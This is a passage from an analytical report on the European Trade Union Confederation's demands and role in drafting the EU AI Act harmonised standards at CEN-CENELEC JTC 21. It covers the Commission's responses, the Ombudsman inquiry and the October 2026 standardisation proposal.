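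Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership on its list. It saw no reason to suspect that some kinds of members advertise their role online more than others. That seems too confident, because consultants sell their expertise and so have more reason than civil servants or union officials to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn.

The two counts may differ more because of their categories than because of their samples. Corporate Europe Observatory groups consultants with companies, because their clients are often companies and they need not disclose who pays them. The Commission's reply does not define "independents", and a self-employed consultant might well choose that label. Moving all 24 consultants out of the corporate group leaves only 38% of the people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list in that group, so the two counts could describe a committee with much the same makeup.

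Who has the majority is not really the main issue for the ETUC, because academics and public authorities do not represent workers. Neither count gives a figure for trade unionists, though all of civil society makes up 9% of Corporate Europe Observatory's list. The counts also do not measure how much people do. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write the standards.

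### What the ETUC asks for

The ETUC has set out its demands mainly in its March 2024 resolution and in its July 2025 response to the Commission's plans to revise Regulation 1025/2012. They apply to standardisation generally:

- The law should name trade unions explicitly. The ETUC wants the term to replace "social interests", to protect unions' particular role.
- The regulation should guarantee continued funding for unions and other societal groups.
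- Unions should be able to take part at national, European and international level at no cost to themselves.
- National standards bodies should have to encourage and facilitate union participation in mirror committees, and report on what they have done.
- Unions should have a role in drafting the Commission's common specifications. If the law lets organisations other than the existing European standards bodies draft harmonised standards, the ETUC wants unions to have a place in their governance and drafting too.

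In December 2025 the ETUC repeated the call for stable funding and also pressed for strong Commission oversight of the standards, according to CEN-CENELEC.

The ETUC does not ask for a vote of its own in either the 2024 resolution or the 2025 response. National bodies hold the votes, so its demand about them is the most important. The regulation's current provisions on societal groups deal with their participation at European level. "Encourage and facilitate" is weak wording, because a national body could satisfy it with a web page and an annual event. The reporting duty would probably have more effect, because it would show for the first time how many mirror committees include a union.

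Naming unions in the law would change little in JTC 21, where the ETUC already holds the seat for social interests. It would mainly guard against another kind of organisation claiming that seat later. Free participation would help less than stable funding, at least at European level, because an expert's working time costs far more than the fees. At the rates published for 2022, a partner of both CEN and CENELEC owed €9,120 a year, plus €570 per committee up to a ceiling.

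### Taking part while objecting

The ETUC is asking for a stronger place in the standards process, although it believes that process should not decide questions of rights. According to its 2024 resolution, when standards work on such questions goes ahead despite its opposition, its first aim is to keep the standards from interfering with existing law and international labour conventions. It also tries to make them "worker friendly" and to protect the role of unions in collective bargaining.

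This is a reasonable position for an organisation without a vote. If the ETUC left JTC 21, the committee would keep writing the same standards with one fewer critic. Giorgi told Corporate Europe Observatory that decisions about fundamental rights cannot go to private organisations, but also that "standards should benefit rights". She asked who would get the data and who would read the report when a system appears to discriminate.

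Still, taking part weakens the objection politically. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission whether it was risky to leave fundamental rights to private stakeholders, the Commission pointed to the organisations active in the drafting, including the ETUC. The Commission was thus using the ETUC's presence to help defend an arrangement the ETUC criticises. More experts and more funding would strengthen that defence.

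The Opinion is a partial solution, because the ETUC could help improve a draft and then mark it as unfavourable if the final text set an acceptable level of harm to workers' rights. Its objection would reach every national body before the vote closed. CEN and CENELEC's technical boards receive a register of Opinions each year, but there appears to be no public record of whether the ETUC has submitted one on an AI Act standard.

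## How the standards bodies and the Commission have responded

Neither the Commission nor CEN and CENELEC appear to have published a direct reply to the ETUC's argument about fundamental rights. The fullest statement of their views is the Commission's February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. Corporate Europe Observatory, rather than the ETUC, prompted that inquiry with a complaint about secrecy and corporate influence in JTC 21, but the Commission's answers are relevant to most of what the ETUC wants.

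### CEN and CENELEC on openness

CEN and CENELEC gave the Ombudsman their own short account, which the European Commission attached to its reply. They said their efforts to inform people about the AI standards went "beyond what was customary for other standards". As evidence they listed a JTC 21 website, a LinkedIn group, a page on their own site and the inclusiveness newsletter. The ETUC, which is asking them to do more, coordinates the newsletter.

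The standards bodies' usual confidentiality rules apply. Experts must keep working documents within the participating bodies. Under a code of conduct, they may not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation when using information from meetings that isn't in the official minutes, unless that person agrees. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. An ETUC expert may therefore not know who another expert works for, and may not be free to tell the ETUC's members after finding out.

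After the 2025 membership survey, the task group that the ETUC chairs proposed several measures to make the process more inclusive. The public cannot read these proposals because they are on the same platform, which requires a login.

In January 2026 CEN and CENELEC signed a cooperation agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) that covers JTC 21. FRA offered its research findings and expertise, which should help a committee made up largely of technical specialists. But the ETUC's main complaint is that the committee lacks a democratic mandate. An adviser cannot supply that mandate, and better advice might even encourage the committee to write more about rights without one. FRA announced no vote or veto, but it will also have a permanent seat, alongside CEN and CENELEC, on the forum that advises the Commission on the AI Act.

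### The faster procedure

In July 2025 the ETUC told the Commission that it supported faster standard-setting in principle, but not if it weakened consensus, inclusiveness or proper checks against EU law. Three months later, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards approved the small drafting groups and the option to skip the formal vote.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* also states that if a draft passes its enquiry and skips the vote, JTC 21 will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. This matters to anyone commenting from outside.

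If the ETUC pointed out during an enquiry that a bias test ignored part-time workers, the working group would normally consider the comment before the formal vote. Under the faster procedure, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without the correction and the Commission could cite it. Vendors that followed the uncorrected text would then have the presumption of conformity until a new version replaced it, which could easily take a year or more.

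CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted the Annex III organisations, which include the ETUC, but did not say whether those organisations agreed. They also stressed that the measures are temporary and that every draft will still go through public enquiry. The enquiry safeguards access, but it does less to protect influence if comments can be dealt with later.

So far no high-risk standard has skipped the formal vote. EN 18286, the only one to finish, had to go to a formal vote because it failed its enquiry. The failure probably helped its critics, because if enough national bodies had voted yes at the enquiry, the 1,288 comments could have been deferred to the next version. The risk management draft could be the first to skip the formal vote, if its enquiry succeeds.

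The measures have not sped up the work much either. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026, but in October only EN 18286 was available.

### What the Commission accepts responsibility for

The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that it was "not responsible for the content" CEN and CENELEC produce, or for how they produce it. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025, European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that this statement was difficult to reconcile with recent case law. In one of those cases, *James Elliott*, the Court had relied on the Commission's monitoring of the drafting.

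In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted rather more, confirming that it must monitor the drafting in detail and assess the final text. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is implemented. CEN and CENELEC must also report to it every six months, including on how they have involved small firms and societal groups. But the Commission maintained that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content if the standards bodies follow the required procedure and the content matches the law.

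This doesn't really answer the ETUC's argument that some of the technical content consists of choices about rights. Anjinho seemed to share that view, writing in her opening letter that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" about the appropriate level of safety and fundamental-rights protection. If the Commission treats such a choice as technical, it leaves the decision to the committee.

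The Commission also pointed to formal objections. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a cited standard that does not fully meet the legal requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The ETUC cannot file an objection, but it could persuade a government to do so. That remedy would come late, because the standard would already have legal effect. The ETUC can also give its views before drafting starts, because the Commission consults Annex III organisations before it submits a standardisation request.

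### Industry and the rules for expert groups

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on legislation and policy. It asked for balanced membership, published affiliations and minutes, and a requirement that consultants name their clients.

The Commission rejected the comparison. Its experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems. It called industry's role "central" because drafting needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards.

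Publishing affiliations would not exclude the people who build AI systems, whom the committee needs. The Commission said only that the proposal's effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need assessing. That is a weak reason, because the two bodies sell standards, not lists of participants. Companies also sit on the Commission's own expert groups as organisations representing an interest, so rules that combine disclosure with industry membership already exist.

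The ETUC also argued in its July 2025 response that national delegation favours established actors, many of them from outside Europe. The Commission did not address this complaint, and the need for industry expertise does not determine which countries' companies should provide it. Euronews reported that US companies accounted for almost a quarter of the company and consultancy representatives whom Corporate Europe Observatory had identified in JTC 21.

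### How the Commission checks the drafts

The ETUC wants stronger checks and a clearer definition of the Commission's responsibility for assessing standards. It cites the Commission's own evaluation, which shows that outside consultants gave negative assessments to 68.7% of the harmonised standards they assessed between 2018 and 2022.

The figure covers harmonised standards in general and counts formal faults as well as substantive ones, so it does not show that two-thirds of standards failed to protect people. It also shows that the reviewers were willing to reject standards, which is to the system's credit.

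For the AI Act, the Commission has decided to use its own staff to review draft standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts, using the consultants' checklist. The main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission did not list fundamental rights among the main problems.

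Two items on the checklist are hard to satisfy together when a standard deals with rights. A standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements, but it should also be clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices". A bias standard that set no maximum gap in selection rates would leave room for such choices, but setting a maximum might amount to interpreting the law. Under the checklist, requirements should also concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 does not fit this well because it is about company procedures, but the Commission cited it anyway.

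The Commission's staff should know the Act better than most consultants would. But the unit that supplies most of the observers in JTC 21 also took part in the 2025 review, so officials may judge texts they have advised on for years. The Commission argues that early advice prevents later rejections, and it probably does, though an outsider would find it easier to reject a draft at the end. The ETUC asked for a stronger consultant system, but for AI the Commission has moved away from relying on consultants.

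The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 is the best evidence that it will refuse an unsuitable standard. It found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act treat risk, and in the purposes of their management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in management standards usually means uncertainty about an organisation's objectives. The Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. The difference matters to workers because a hiring tool that wrongly rejects older applicants harms them even if the employer meets all its objectives. Still, it is easier for the Commission to refuse an existing international standard than one it requested and has awaited for years.

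The Commission said in February 2026 that it was not planning at that stage to adopt common specifications, the fallback that the ETUC accepts. It might issue guidance to cover the delays, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance could help vendors but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Who can see drafts and minutes

Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for access to harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. In its *Public.Resource.Org* ruling of March 2024, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in releasing them, because people must be able to see the law.

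The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. A standard has no legal effect before citation, so in its view drafts, experts' contributions and minutes are not part of EU law and the ruling gives nobody a right to them. It added that it must refuse to release such material to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It had also told Corporate Europe Observatory in August 2025 that the department responsible did not hold JTC 21's agendas, minutes or list of affiliations. Some Commission officials can, however, log in to the platform where CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's documents.

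The Commission is right about what the Court decided, but it goes too far in treating the matter as closed. In April 2026, Anjinho pointed out in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. There might also be an overriding public interest in releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and only a new case would settle the matter.

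EN 18286 should now be open to anyone, since the Commission has cited it, but the ruling does not help a trade union read the risk management draft while the union can still influence the wording. The ETUC also noted in July 2025 that the national standards bodies had agreed to free read-only access to finished standards, but ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had not. That could affect the AI Act's logging standard, which is coming from an ISO-led project.

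### The Ombudsman's decision

By April 2026 Anjinho was satisfied that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness, but not satisfied about transparency. She asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more transparency from the standards bodies.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and the standards were subject to "meaningful substantive review" before approval. She also noted the Commission's work to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions, which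 the summary does not list. Her news item two days later was headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The decision weakens any claim that private bodies write the AI Act standards without public control, but it does not settle the ETUC's argument. Anjinho examined whether the Commission had done its job properly, not whether legislators should have given these questions to a standards committee. She also has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, and the Commission is free to ignore her suggestions.

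If the Commission wants to act on them, a sensible first step would be to ask CEN and CENELEC to include the number of experts from each type of organisation in their six-monthly reports, and then to publish the figures.

### The October 2026 proposal

The Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation on 6 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), it wants to widen participation for smaller firms and hopes to cut the average time needed for a standard from six years to four. Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, told the EESC hearing in March that the revision was a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic strategy.

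The table compares the ETUC's demands with the summary in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

| ETUC demand | Proposal, in summary |
|---|---|
| Name trade unions in the law | Refers to civil society; no separate mention of unions |
| Keep workers' rights out of standards | No such limit mentioned |
| Guarantee funding for societal groups | No guarantee mentioned |
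| Make national standards bodies facilitate union participation and report on it | Stronger duties to ensure effective participation by civil society and others, plus unspecified transparency and accountability rules |
| Give unions a role in any other bodies that draft standards | Other bodies could contribute to urgent or specialised work; no union role mentioned |
| Use common specifications only as a fallback, with union participation | A "targeted fallback measure"; no union role mentioned |

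The duties on national bodies look like the most useful part for the ETUC. But they cover small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities together, so unless the final law is more specific, a national body might be able to comply without recruiting any trade unionists.

The biggest disappointment is the apparent lack of a limit on scope, especially since employers and the EESC had supported one. The proposal would also allow interim texts to support conformity while the full standards are being developed. If those texts did not go through public enquiry first, the ETUC could lose its chance to comment before companies relied on them.

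In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Small Business Standards and two allied organisations worried that the proposal would limit their role to "the development of requested standards", a problem that may affect unions too. A similar limit on the ETUC should not exclude it from work on the AI Act standards, because the Commission requested them. But such a limit could make it harder for the ETUC to take part in projects the Commission has not requested, such as ISO's work on AI in the workplace, where the ETUC has some of its strongest objections.

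The same groups fear that free access to standards will create costs that reduce support for their experts. The ETUC has reason to share this concern, as its grant is the smallest of the four. Even so, the groups acknowledged that the proposal broadly keeps the existing framework for including stakeholders. On 3 December, in Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), they welcomed the proposal's aims but asked for stronger representation. OpenForum Europe was more enthusiastic, and Adach wrote on its behalf that open-source communities would benefit significantly.

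The ETUC does not appear to have published a reaction by early December. It still has time to seek amendments because the Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on the text. Any changes will probably come too late for the first AI Act standards, which JTC 21 is drafting under the existing regulation.
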